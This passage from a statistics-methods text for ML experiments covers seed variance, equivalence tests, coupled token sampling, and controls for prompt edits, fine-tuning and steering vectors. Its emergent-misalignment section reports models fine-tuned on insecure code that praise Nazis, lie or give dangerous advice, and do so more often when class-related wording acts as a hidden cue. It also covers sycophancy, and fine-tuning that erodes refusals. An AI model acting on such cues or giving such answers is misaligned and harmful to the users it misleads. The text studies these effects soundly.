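The apparent benefit of more data disappeared with three new seeds per size, though that is too few to rule out a small benefit. For seed 42, going from 2,000 to 2,348 examples had reduced the error rate by 1.0 percentage point, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 2.0. That interval was a reasonable estimate of the difference between those two models on questions of this kind, but it did not account for variation between training runs. The larger gain from fine-tuning held up, since all 16 trained models made fewer errors than the best prompt without fine-tuning, which had an error rate of 6.2%.

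### How many runs an equivalence claim needs

Two or three runs are usually too few to detect a real difference between two methods, yet researchers often conclude from a nonsignificant result that the methods perform equally well. To support equivalence, they need to choose a margin δ in advance, the smallest difference that would matter in practice, and then show that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and δ.

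Knopov and Shvai give a formula for the number of runs. If the methods are truly equal and s is the standard deviation between measured run scores, an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence requires about

n = 2s²(1.645 + 1.282)²/δ² ≈ 17s²/δ²

runs per arm. In the example with s² = 4.25, a margin of 2 points requires about 20 runs per arm, and a margin of 1 point more than 70. With three runs, the 90% interval would typically extend 3.6 points each way, so even an observed difference of exactly zero would normally fail to show equivalence within 2 points.

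Knopov compared two ways of training an image model, with two runs of each. The scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were within 0.006 of each other, but the test could not show that the methods were equivalent to within 0.01. Given the variation in those four runs, the experiment had only about a 3% chance of showing this. It would have needed 12 runs per method if the methods were exactly equal, and about 42 if the true difference was the same as the observed one.

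The number of runs needed varies greatly between tasks. Among the 25 BERT models, the standard deviation between runs was 0.5 points on a sentiment recognition test and 6.1 points on a small test of whether one sentence follows from another. For a margin of 1 point, the formula gives 5 runs per method on the sentiment test and 636 on the other.

A pilot can supply the estimate of s, but a main experiment sized from that estimate is often too small. When Knopov and Shvai used pilots of five runs per method on a collection of 1,000 small image networks, the main experiments demonstrated equivalence 60% to 66% of the time instead of 80%. Replacing the pilot's variance with an upper confidence limit raised this to between 78% and 80%, but required about one and a half times as many runs. Rare failures are harder to plan for because a few runs can easily miss them. If 10% of runs collapse, there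 is a 59% chance that none of five runs will.

### The same training seed in both arms

Researchers often train both arms of an experiment with the same list of seeds. As with prompts, pairing runs by seed doesn't change the estimated effect, and it makes the estimate more precise only if the paired scores are positively correlated.

In some systems, same-seed results from the two arms are very highly correlated. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, trained a simulated government to set taxes, with and without a universal basic income, using 22 seeds in each arm. The correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. For one training objective, basic income reduced wealth inequality by 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval of 0.027 to 0.052 when runs were paired by seed. The unpaired interval included zero. Sharma attributes the correlations to the seed leading learning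 towards one of a few tax regimes, with basic income adjusting policy within the regime but not changing which one emerges.

Other experiments show little or no such correlation. In Reveron-Fonseca's experiment, the gaps between same-seed runs had a spread of about 12 points, almost exactly what unrelated runs would give. Knopov and Shvai list same-seed correlations from −0.51 to 0.80 for the paired comparisons they examined, though each extreme comes from only five pairs.

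How much a shared seed helps when comparing training runs depends on whether the change between arms leads training to a different solution. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied networks partway through training, altered one copy slightly and trained both on identical data in identical order (*The Butterfly Effect*). Early in training from scratch, altering a single weight was enough to lead the copies to different solutions. Pretrained networks were far more stable, which makes a shared seed more promising for fine-tuning. But stability differed greatly between tasks, and more pretraining sometimes reduced it. If the arms use different training data, a shared seed may match only their starting weights, because the same shuffle puts different examples in each position.

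A researcher should first find out what the seed controls. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed set the starting weights but not the order of the data, so every run used the examples in the same order. The reported variation between seeds therefore left out the effect of data order.

Training one arm twice with the same seed shows how far the seed determines the result. *LODESTAR* (2026) describes such a rerun for a system that chooses between candidate answers. The average score moved by 0.0010, compared with a standard deviation of 0.0054 across three seeds. This check is necessary but not sufficient, because the seed might determine the result within each arm without making the arms resemble each other.

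The direct way to check whether a shared seed matters is to correlate the two arms' run scores across seeds, but this takes many pairs. With ten pairs, unrelated runs can easily produce a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5 by chance. Correlating scores on individual test items provides more data, but the same items tend to be hard for any two models, so the useful comparison is between same-seed and different-seed pairs. In Knopov's image experiment, the item-score correlations were 0.878 for same-seed pairs and 0.876 for different-seed pairs, which gives no sign that the shared seed mattered.

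Pairing can also widen the confidence interval when there are few runs. With three pairs, the paired analysis has only three differences to work with, so its 95% interval extends 4.30 standard errors each way, compared with 2.78 for the unpaired analysis. The correlation between paired results must exceed about 0.58 before the paired interval is typically narrower. With ten pairs, about 0.14 is enough. The researcher should choose the analysis before seeing which gives the better result. If she matched the seeds by design, the paired analysis is safer, because a negative correlation would make the unpaired interval too narrow.

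### Shared randomness in token generation

The sampling seed is easier to control because regenerating an answer takes far less computation than retraining a model. Sampling noise changed scores on the 30 questions of AIME'24 by up to 15 points, and Wang found that in paired comparisons this noise is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Collecting several answers per prompt reduces sampling noise, as does giving both models the same random numbers.

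A language model assigns a probability p(t) to every possible next token t. One way to sample from these probabilities is to draw a random number g(t) for each token from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, and pick the token with the largest value of

log p(t) + g(t).

This selects each token with exactly its probability p(t). *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis et al., 2025) uses the same g(t) for both models at each position. If the models assign the same probabilities, they pick the same token, and if the probabilities are close, they usually do. Each model still gives every answer as often as it would alone, so its average score doesn't change.

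Suppose a prompt has two possible one-token answers, and the original model gives the right one 60% of the time and the steered model 70%.

| Result | Separate randomness | Shared randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 42% | 60% |
| Only the original right | 18% | 0% |
| Only the steered model right | 28% | 10% |
| Both wrong | 12% | 30% |

The steered model leads by 10 points in both columns. But the variance of the difference for one pair of answers is 0.45 with separate randomness and 0.09 with shared randomness. The shared design therefore needs a fifth as many answers for the same precision.

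Savings on real tests are smaller. When Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about computer science, sharing the noise reduced the number of samples needed by 40%. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models and was essentially zero for very different ones. The method is simplest when both models have the same vocabulary, as a model and its steered or fine-tuned version normally do. The benefit may fade in long answers once the texts diverge, because the same noise then applies to different sentences.

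*Scoring What Matters* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) couples whole answers instead of tokens. It draws an answer from the original model and keeps it as the updated model's answer with probability min(1, p_updated/p_original), where each p is a model's probability of writing that answer. Otherwise, it draws a new answer from those that the updated model is more likely to write than the original. This too preserves each model's own distribution. When the answers match, their scores cancel, so the judge need not read them. In three reinforcement-learning runs of a small Qwen model, the coupling and skipped judgements together cut the total cost of generation and judging by 46% to 51% at similar precision.

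Neither method reduces training variation. In the example with three runs per arm, removing all 0.5 points of evaluation noise would lower the standard error only from 1.68 to 1.63. Shared randomness is therefore most useful for comparing two particular models, such as the same model with and without a steering vector.

### Why shared randomness can change a win rate

Many evaluations report a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to the other's. In the table above, the steered model wins 28% of the time with separate randomness and 10% with shared randomness. This difference would remain with more data, because a win rate depends on the joint distribution of the two models' answers, meaning how often each pair of answers occurs together. An average difference depends only on how often each model gives each answer.

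With two models and only right or wrong answers, wins minus losses comes to 10 points either way, so the same model comes out ahead. With three models even the ranking can change. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with two prompts:

| Model | Right on prompt 1 | Right on prompt 2 | Average win rate, separate | Average win rate, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 100% | 15.5% | 5.3% |
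| B | 48% | 90% | 15.7% | 2.3% |
| C | 50% | 89% | 16.2% | 3.0% |

C ranks first when randomness is separate, and A ranks first when it is shared. A also has the highest average accuracy, at 70%. The rankings differ because these win rates ignore ties. Counting a tie as half a win would make the rankings agree here, since wins minus losses are the same in both designs.

That remedy doesn't always work when answers have more than two levels of quality. Suppose two models each give poor, fair and good answers equally often. If their answers are independent, the models win equally often. If the answers instead occur in the pairs poor–fair, fair–good and good–poor, the second model wins two thirds of the time, even though both models have the same average quality.

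Corvelo Benz and colleagues also tested six Llama models on 500 open-ended questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. With independent randomness, the 8-billion-parameter model and a compressed version of it tied for first, winning 38.6% and 38.3% of comparisons. With shared randomness, the rates were 36.7% and 35.6%, and the original ranked first alone. The team suggests that an apparent advantage in ordinary evaluations may be "confounded by the randomness inherent to the generation process". But independent randomness affects the score, not the choice of model, so it does not bias the ordinary win rate.

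The two win rates measure different things. Separate randomness is appropriate when the question is how users would compare two independently written answers. To find out how often switching models changes the result when the random draws stay the same, a researcher needs shared randomness, although the answer then depends on how the draws are shared. Likewise, in the steering experiment, the average effect of −12 points does not depend on whether the arms share their random numbers, but the proportion of prompts on which steering reduces flattery does. A researcher who reports that proportion, or a win rate, should state how she generated the pairs and counted ties.

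## Comparison conditions for prompt edits and fine-tuning data

Even with matched prompts, settings and seeds, an intervention usually changes more than the researcher intends. Rewriting a patient's record from male to female also alters its wording, and fine-tuning a model on insecure code also gives it practice in writing code. A comparison with the original prompt or model therefore measures the intended and incidental changes together. To isolate the intended change, the researcher needs a comparison condition that includes the incidental ones. For a prompt edit, this can be a paraphrase; for fine-tuning data, a set of harmless answers; and for a steering vector, a random direction.

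### Compound treatments

*Constructed measures and causal inference* (2020) describes a compound treatment as one that can come about through several more specific versions. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives breastfeeding as an example, because some mothers stop within three months and some supplement it with other food. Imbens's complaint about "the effect of obesity" also concerned a compound treatment.

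Write Y(k) for the outcome under version k, and let p₁(k) and p₀(k) be the shares of each arm that receive that version. Without confounding, the difference between the arms estimates

Σ p₁(k)·E[Y(k)] − Σ p₀(k)·E[Y(k)].

If all versions of a treatment have the same effect, their shares in the test set don't matter. Epidemiologists call this assumption treatment-variation irrelevance. When it fails, the estimate is an average that depends on the mix of versions. Suppose that changing a patient's gender raises referrals by 2 points when the record shows gender through pronouns, and by 8 points when it uses a label such as "28F". A test set with equal numbers of each gives an estimate of 5 points.

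*Compared to What?* argues that every prompt edit is a compound treatment, because an attribute such as gender can reach the model only through particular words. A researcher can define the edit so narrowly that its versions no longer differ, try many versions and show that the effect is stable, or settle for an average effect across versions. *Compared to What?* uses an average and tests whether it exceeds the effect of harmless rewording.

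### Changing a patient's gender or paraphrasing a sentence

The team started with 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, leaving out those where gender is clinically relevant. When they swapped every gendered word, a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions. When they reworded one sentence and left the gender as it was, the model changed its answer on 14.1%. Without this second comparison, the 14.9% would have looked like clear evidence of sensitivity to gender.

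The gap of 0.8 points amounts to about seven questions, with a one-sided p-value of 0.272. The gap and p-value imply a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the true gap could plausibly be from −2 to 3 points. A 70-billion-parameter model changed its answers less often, on 7.4% of questions after a gender swap and 6.0% after a paraphrase, and this gap was significant (p = 0.038). The larger model therefore does seem to react to gender, but the effect is much smaller than the 7.4% rate.

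A fair paraphrase has to change as much text as the edit does. On one medical question, the share of answers that Llama-3.1-8B changed rose from 6% to 14% as paraphrases altered more of the text, from 5% of the tokens to 60%. The team therefore measured the share of tokens that each edit changed and had another language model write a paraphrase that changed the same share, to within half a percentage point. For each prompt they then calculated

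Δ = d(original, edited) − d(original, paraphrased),

where d measures how far apart the model's answer probabilities are under two prompts. A paired t-test shows whether the average Δ is above zero, meaning that the edit moves the model more than a rewording of equal length.

They applied this approach to MedPerturb, a benchmark whose creators had reported that a patient's gender and writing style influence language models more than they influence human experts. It has 100 patient descriptions, with three yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether the patient can manage at home. The four edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added hesitant phrases or added colourful ones. Three questions, four edits, two Llama models and five measures of change made 120 tests. After a correction for multiple testing, five were significant, all for colourful language with the smaller model.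 No gender edit had a significant effect.

The five results overlap because they measure answers to only two of the questions in several ways. The colourful edits also had an advantage because they typically changed more than half the tokens, while many of the paraphrases changed less. For the gender edits, 98% of the paraphrases matched the edits in length, so unequal length can't explain why those edits failed to stand out.

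The method can detect a strong effect. When the team asked whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed the smaller model's answer for 87% of patients and the larger model's for 96%. This is only weak evidence that the method can detect subtle effects, which are hard to detect with 100 descriptions.

### Measuring the direction of a change

The share of changed answers is a poor measure of bias because it ignores the direction of the changes. Suppose a gender swap changes 50 diagnoses from serious to minor, while paraphrases change 25 from serious to minor and 25 from minor to serious. Both change 50 diagnoses, but only the gender swap systematically disadvantages anyone.

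To measure direction, the team used 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. They asked two Qwen3 models which occupation each person had and recorded the log-odds of "professor", which is the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of "nurse". They then fitted

log-odds after swap − log-odds after paraphrase = β·d + error,

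where d is +1 for a biography changed from male to female and −1 for the reverse. The estimate of β was −0.49 for the 32-billion-parameter model and −0.52 for the 8-billion one, so making the person female lowered the odds of "professor".

A shift of −0.5 in log-odds would lower an undecided model's probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. These models were seldom undecided, since their log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20. In the larger model, gender swaps therefore changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrases did. That model would have looked almost unbiased if only changed answers had been counted.

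Because the two directions had equal numbers of biographies, β is half the difference between their average changes. Any effect of a swap that doesn't depend on direction cancels, as does any average effect of the paraphrase that is the same for men's and women's biographies. The choice of baseline therefore matters little. When the team used an irrelevant added sentence as the baseline instead of the paraphrase, the estimates were −0.49 and −0.57.

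The same reasoning weakens one of the paper's negative results. On DiscrimEval, a set of 70 yes-or-no decisions about people, changing the person from white to Black raised Llama-3.1-70B's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average. Neither this nor any of the other 13 demographic changes passed the test against paraphrases, but that test compared only how much the answers moved and ignored the direction. Paraphrases could explain an average shift of 1.00 only if they also pushed answers consistently towards "yes", which the test could not show.

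### Whether a paraphrase is the right comparison

A paraphrase is only one possible null, the condition that represents "no effect". The team also compared the MedPerturb edits with two other nulls, which were sampling more answers to the unchanged prompt and adding a sentence about a family member coming to the appointment. The table counts the combinations of edit, question and model in which the edit had a significantly larger effect than the null, out of 12 for gender and 12 for style.

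| Comparison condition | What it accounts for | Gender edits | Style edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged prompt, sampled again | The model's random choice of words | 2 | 12 |
| Irrelevant sentence added | A small change to the text | 0 | Several |
| Paraphrase of matched length | Rewording a similar share of the text | 0 | 2 |

The first row comes from a different statistical test, which may explain part of its disagreement with the last row. Even so, the conclusion about style clearly depends on the null, much more than the conclusion about gender does.

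Another objection is that paraphrases can carry meaning. One of the team's paraphrases changed a patient's ache from "somewhat intense" to "fairly intense", and a doctor might reasonably treat those two patients differently. If paraphrases change answers for good medical reasons, they set the baseline too high, and the comparison can miss a real effect of gender. The team acknowledges this and interprets its null results as a failure to distinguish the gender edit from the paraphrases, which is a weaker claim than that gender has no effect.

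These objections limit what a null result can prove, but they don't justify going back to the original prompt as the only comparison. That comparison assumes that rewording has no effect, and the 14.1% is evidence that it does. The 14.9% is still a valid measure of the total effect. A hospital may find it alarming that diagnoses change so often when someone rewrites a record for the other gender, whatever the cause. It needs the paraphrases to attribute the changes to gender in particular.

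To depend less on any one null, a researcher can write several paraphrases of each record, have a clinician check that the medical facts are unchanged, and express gender in several ways. All versions of a record form one cluster, so she should average within records before testing. If the edit has an opposite, she should also compare the two directions, as in the biography experiment.

### Emergent misalignment and its two controls

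A fine-tuning dataset combines even more changes than a prompt edit. It has a topic, a format and a style of answer, and training on any dataset changes the model's weights. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, whose discovery Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*. Betley and an earlier team fine-tuned a model to answer ordinary Python requests with insecure code, without telling the user it was insecure. The model then sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice when asked about subjects unrelated to code.

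Betley's team trained models on two control datasets to test alternative explanations. Fine-tuning on any code might weaken a model's safety training, or learning to write insecure code might do so even when the user wants it.

| Training data | User's request | Model's answer | Explanation tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Ordinary coding task | Insecure code, with no warning | – |
| Secure code | Ordinary coding task | Secure code | Any training on such coding tasks causes misalignment |
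| Insecure code for teaching | Insecure code, for a stated legitimate purpose | The same insecure code | Learning to write insecure code causes misalignment, whatever the request |

Neither control produced broad misalignment, which counts against both explanations. Betley's team suggested that a legitimate request provides an innocent reason for the insecure code, so training doesn't teach the model to act with malicious intent.

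However, the teaching control doesn't isolate intent. In a sample printed in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the user claims to be validating a security scanner, describes the task and notes that the code will intentionally contain vulnerabilities. The prompt therefore differs from the ordinary request in wording and length as well as purpose.

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching data with seven seeds and found almost no misalignment on the standard test questions. When they surrounded the same questions with wording about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with both kinds of prompt, so the wording alone did not cause the misalignment. The most likely explanation is that the teaching-style wording had become a cue for bad behaviour, and that the models looked safe on the standard questions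 partly because those questions lacked it.

The result varies between models. GPT-4o's misalignment rate with the class wording was only 0.3%, while *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) includes a comparison in which the teaching control did not lower judged misalignment. The original finding therefore shows that some models can learn to write insecure code on request and still behave well on ordinary questions, but not that the training left them harmless.

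### Harmless answers to the same prompts

Many studies compare a model trained on harmful data only with the original model. Let Y be the rate of harmful answers. The comparison then has two parts:

Y(harmful) − Y(original) = [Y(harmful) − Y(harmless)] + [Y(harmless) − Y(original)],

where "harmless" is a model trained on the same prompts with harmless answers, using the same recipe. The first bracket is the effect of making the answers harmful. The second is the effect of fine-tuning on those prompts at all, and the original model gives no indication of its size.

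Fine-tuning on harmless data can greatly increase a model's compliance with harmful requests, depending on the dataset. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained chat models on 1,600 examples from ordinary datasets. The original Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests. After training on either of two sets of general instructions or a set of harmless coding tasks, it complied with 34% to 59%. Training on school mathematics or medical examination questions left compliance between 0.3% and 1.4%.

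A researcher who fine-tuned this model on harmful instructions and compared it only with the original could easily attribute a 30-point increase to the harmful content, even though harmless instructions would have caused the same increase. Using mathematics problems as the control would not reveal the mistake, because they barely change the model's refusals. The control data therefore have to be harmless and have prompts that match those in the harmful data.

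It is unclear whether Betley's secure-code control meets that standard. Dubiński and colleagues describe it as secure answers to the same requests, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the secure and insecure datasets share less than 5% of their prompts. If so, the control matches the topic and format but not the individual requests.

For the 12 other harmful datasets in their EMERGE benchmark, Domingues and colleagues used controls that did share the prompts. On a scale where 1 is the worst possible, the average shift towards misalignment was 0.233 for the harmful versions and −0.023 across all the controls, so the second bracket was close to zero on average. But one control, a model trained on secure code, shifted by 0.275. No other control exceeded 0.090. Harmless training did much more damage in Cao's experiments, perhaps partly because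 the learning rate was 20 times as high. Each study needs to measure the second bracket because its size depends on the training recipe.

The original model should stay in the experiment as a third arm, since a company deciding on a release still needs to know the total effect of the training. A claim about harmful content should rest on the difference from the harmless control. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a design with all three arms in four model families. It uses the same training recipe for secure and insecure code within each family.

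Even when the prompts match, the answers can still differ in other ways. Harmful answers may be shorter, for example, or less like what the model would have written. In a related experiment, Dubiński and colleagues found more misalignment when the model had assigned lower probability to the training answers before fine-tuning. A researcher can reduce such differences by having the same model write both sets of answers, with the same instructions on length and style, and can then check how much probability the original model assigns to each set.

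Format is easier to match, but it can change the size of the effect. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. Across their datasets and models, changing the format reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. Format, like the base model, causes no bias when both arms share it. But if one model is trained on bad medical advice and another on insecure code, a difference in misalignment could come from the format rather than the subject.

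## Comparison conditions and dose for steering vectors

Any large enough change to a model's activations disturbs what it writes, so steering can make a model flatter its user less even if the steering vector has nothing to do with flattery. To attribute an effect to the vector's direction, a researcher has to steer the same model in other directions as well, and decide which properties those directions should share with the original vector.

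### Building a vector from contrasting pairs

The usual method is contrastive activation addition, or CAA. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, illustrates it with a preference for immediate rewards. A question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week, as options A and B. Braun gives the model Llama 2 7B the question twice, once followed by the letter of the impatient answer and once by the letter of the patient one, and records the activations at that letter in layer 13. Subtracting the patient activations from the impatient ones gives a difference d_i for question i, which is a list of 4,096 numbers. The steering vector is the average over n questions,

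v = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_n) / n,

and steering adds α·v to the activations, where α is the dose.

Averaging removes details that vary from pair to pair, but it keeps any difference between the two answers that is the same in every pair. If the impatient answer were always B, v would partly be a direction for writing "B". Tan, Chanin and colleagues therefore randomised which letter stood for the wanted answer in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024).

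The sample of questions also adds some randomness, much as a training seed does. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. For most of 36 behaviours, Braun found that a vector built from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one built from 500. *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that with only 5 to 30 pairs, vectors for the same behaviour varied too much to usefully compare different ways of building them. A study that uses so few pairs should build several vectors from fresh samples before drawing conclusions about the method.

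### Random directions of equal length

The simplest comparison is a random vector of the same length as the steering vector, and sometimes it is enough. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) steered a small Qwen model along a direction that separates English from Chinese text. The share of Chinese characters in its answers rose from almost nothing to 99.4%, while a random vector of equal length raised it to only 2.7%.

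Flattery is harder to test because random vectors can reduce it too. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) measured the log-odds that a model picks the answer matching its user's opinion. They steered two models with vectors for critical characters, such as a sceptic or a judge, and with ten random vectors of equal length. On Gemma 2 27B, the random vectors lowered the log-odds by only 0.15 on average, and the critical characters lowered it by a further 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations. On Qwen 3 32B, the random vectors lowered it by 0.76 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.91 between vectors, and the characters lowered it by only a further 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations. Part of the improvement in Qwen could therefore have come from steering with almost any vector. One plausible reason is that Qwen started out choosing the flattering answer 84% of the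 time, compared with 59.7% for Gemma. Damage that makes choices more random moves both rates towards 50%, which is a larger drop for Qwen.

Ten random vectors are too few for a formal test. If none of B random directions does as well as the real one, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is about 0.09 when B is ten. Adding more test prompts doesn't help, because the comparison is between directions.

### Equal disturbance instead of equal length

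Two vectors of equal length can disturb a model very differently, since it may be sensitive to changes in one direction and almost indifferent to changes in another. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, propose matching the disturbance itself. They measure it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the original model gives token t the probability p(t) and the steered model gives it q(t), then

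KL(p‖q) = Σ p(t) · log[p(t)/q(t)],

which is zero when the two models agree exactly. A divergence of 0.1 is about the gap between a 50–50 choice and a 71–29 one.

The team's budget, κ, is the average divergence on neutral prompts, which have nothing to do with the behaviour under study. For every vector, real or random, they adjusted the dose until κ was between 0.09 and 0.11. For small doses,

κ ≈ ½ · α² · vᵀFv,

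where F is the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to a small push in each direction. The product vᵀFv is a single number, the sensitivity along v. Suppose that two vectors both have length 1, with sensitivities of 0.02 and 0.08. At a dose of 3.2 the less sensitive direction gives a disturbance of 0.1 and the other gives 0.4. To bring both to 0.1, the researcher has to halve the dose of the more sensitive one.

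Let g be the gradient of the behaviour score, meaning how fast the score rises with a small push in each direction. The effect of steering is then roughly α·(v·g), and replacing α with the value that uses up the budget gives

effect ≈ √(2κ) · (v·g) / √(vᵀFv).

With κ fixed, a vector has a larger effect on the behaviour only if a larger share of the disturbance it causes is a change in that behaviour. If length is fixed instead, a vector can also have a larger effect because it disturbs the model more overall.

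Matching vectors by length is still reasonable for testing whether a push of a given size matters. Matching them by disturbance addresses the more common objection that the vector works by damaging the model. The disturbance match holds only for the chosen neutral prompts and the number of tokens scored (16 in this case), so a vector could stay within the disturbance limit and still do damage elsewhere. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports a similar problem, in which steering against social stereotypes in fine-tuned models mainly suppressed unrelated outputs and overall scores hid this.

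### Three families of random directions

Luo and colleagues tested a CAA vector against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B on 128 items. It raised their score for the non-sycophantic answer by 4.23 on the log-odds scale. They compared it with 320 directions from each of three families, all at the same disturbance:

- **Isotropic** directions are completely random. In a space with thousands of dimensions, they are nearly perpendicular to the real vector.
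- **PCA** directions are random mixtures of the eight directions along which the model's activations vary most.
- **Sign-randomized** directions come from the same pairs as the real vector. A coin toss for each pair decides whether to reverse its difference d_i before averaging, which is meant to scramble the link with sycophancy and keep everything else about the construction.

| Family | Effect exceeded by the top 5% | Directions that beat the real vector | Adjusted p-value | Share with a cosine of at least 0.5 |
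|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0% |
| PCA | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomized | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 25.3% |

The team had set a threshold of 0.01 in advance, so the vector passed against two families and failed against the sign-randomized one. At the usual threshold of 0.05, it would have passed against all three.

The isotropic directions raised the score by 1.12 points on average, so we can attribute 1.12 points of the total effect to disturbance of that size and the remaining 3.11 to the vector's direction. The small-dose formula predicts an average change of zero for isotropic directions, because each is as likely as its opposite. The 1.12 points therefore come from something the formula omits, which is consistent with the drop in flattery that random vectors caused in the larger Qwen model. But disturbance alone can't explain the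 total effect, since reversing the real vector lowered the score by 3.90.

A vector's failure in this comparison means little if no vector could pass. To check that one could, Luo and colleagues tested a vector that switches English text to French in Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, using a slightly different method of randomizing signs. The vector beat all three comparison families in both models.

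### Why sign-randomized directions resemble the real vector

Suppose that every pair gave the same difference d, so the real vector was also d. After random reversals, the average would be d multiplied by a small positive or negative number. When the researcher scaled this average up to the required disturbance, the result would be either the real vector or its exact opposite.

Real differences agree only partly. Luo and colleagues show that the cosine between a sign-randomized vector and the real one has a standard deviation of about

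A = rms(d_i · u) / rms(‖d_i‖),

where u is the real vector scaled to length 1 and rms is the root mean square over pairs. A is therefore the typical share of a pair's difference that lies along the real vector. It was 0.61 here, and the measured standard deviation was 0.58. The number of pairs cancels out of the formula, so collecting more of them won't make the two kinds of vector less alike. In 21 combinations of training pairs and layers from two Qwen series, the standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92.

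All four directions that beat the real vector were similar to it, with cosines between 0.80 and 0.93. The test's p-value is still sound if, in the absence of any real concept, either order of subtraction would have been equally likely for each pair. Similarity between the vectors doesn't affect that condition, but it does affect how to interpret a failure. The real vector failed to stand out clearly enough from a set that includes near-copies of itself, which is different from being beaten by unrelated directions.

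Beating isotropic random directions does not establish that CAA found the one direction for sycophancy, because many other vectors would have beaten them too. In the same measurements, across all three families, directions whose cosine with the real vector was about 0.3 produced 73% of its effect, and those near 0.5 produced 85%. These figures come from one behaviour at one layer of one model.

A high value of A is also desirable, because Braun and colleagues found that steering works better and more reliably when the differences between pairs point in similar directions. This means sign-randomized comparisons distinguish vectors least well where steering is most likely to succeed. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested CAA on seven behaviours in four models and found much larger effects than with length-matched, label-shuffled or KL-matched directions. Researchers who use shuffled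 directions should examine the full spread of their effects, because these directions resemble the real vector's opposite as often as the vector itself. Their average effect can therefore be close to zero even when some of them work almost as well as the real vector.

The condition on the order of subtraction is doubtful in Luo and colleagues' own data. In every pair they used to build the vector, the wanted answer began with "No" and the other with "Yes", so even a clear pass could have come from a direction for contradicting people. To check, they wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one with a user who gets the fact wrong and one with a user who gets it right. Across two models and two scoring methods, steering raised the true answer's score in all four cases when the user was wrong, but lowered it in three of the four when the user was right. Comparing the vector with random directions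 would not have revealed this problem, because it was in what the vector represents.

### Setting the dose or choosing it by results

When a researcher sets the dose using data other than the test prompts, the rule for setting it is part of the intervention's definition. Luo and colleagues set the dose using only neutral prompts, so they estimated the effect of steering at a given level of disturbance, and the test answers could not influence the dose.

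Picking the dose that does best on the test prompts biases the estimated effect upward. Suppose that none of 15 doses has any effect and that each estimate has a standard error of 2 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 15 would show an effect of about 3.5 points on average. Because all the doses share the same prompts, the errors are correlated, which reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it.

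As with other settings, the remedy is to tune the dose on prompts that are not in the test. Kelkar and colleagues tuned on half their questions and tested on the other half. They repeated the split with several seeds and used the dose chosen most often, so 12% to 15% of each test set had appeared in the tuning half of another split. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) describes using five questions to search for the dose and layer that express a trait most strongly while keeping average coherence at 75 or above. Tuning on five questions may lead to a poor dose, but the estimate for that dose is still unbiased if the final test uses different questions.

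Researchers should tune the dose for each comparison vector with as much effort as they tune the real vector's, rather than reuse the real vector's dose. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) applies the same rule to every steering method it compares, searching for the dose at which each reaches the same coherence.

A dose chosen to keep side effects within a limit can exceed that limit on new data, even when a researcher chooses it carefully. Raj chose the dose with the largest effect that kept accuracy on three standard tests within a set margin, then tested it unchanged on new questions. The behavioural effects carried over well. But with a margin of 1 percentage point, only 37.5% of the chosen doses both had a clear behavioural effect and kept accuracy within the margin on new data. With a margin of 3 points, 72.7% did. Some doses had probably passed the first time by luck. Others may have failed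 only because the accuracy condition applied to the lower end of the confidence interval for the change in accuracy. With about 1,500 questions, that lower end can easily fall a point below zero even if there is no true loss.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a network that splits GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features, each with its own direction. They steered the model with the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after harmful fine-tuning, and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. They tried 15 doses of each and reported misalignment at the highest dose that left at most 10% of answers incoherent.

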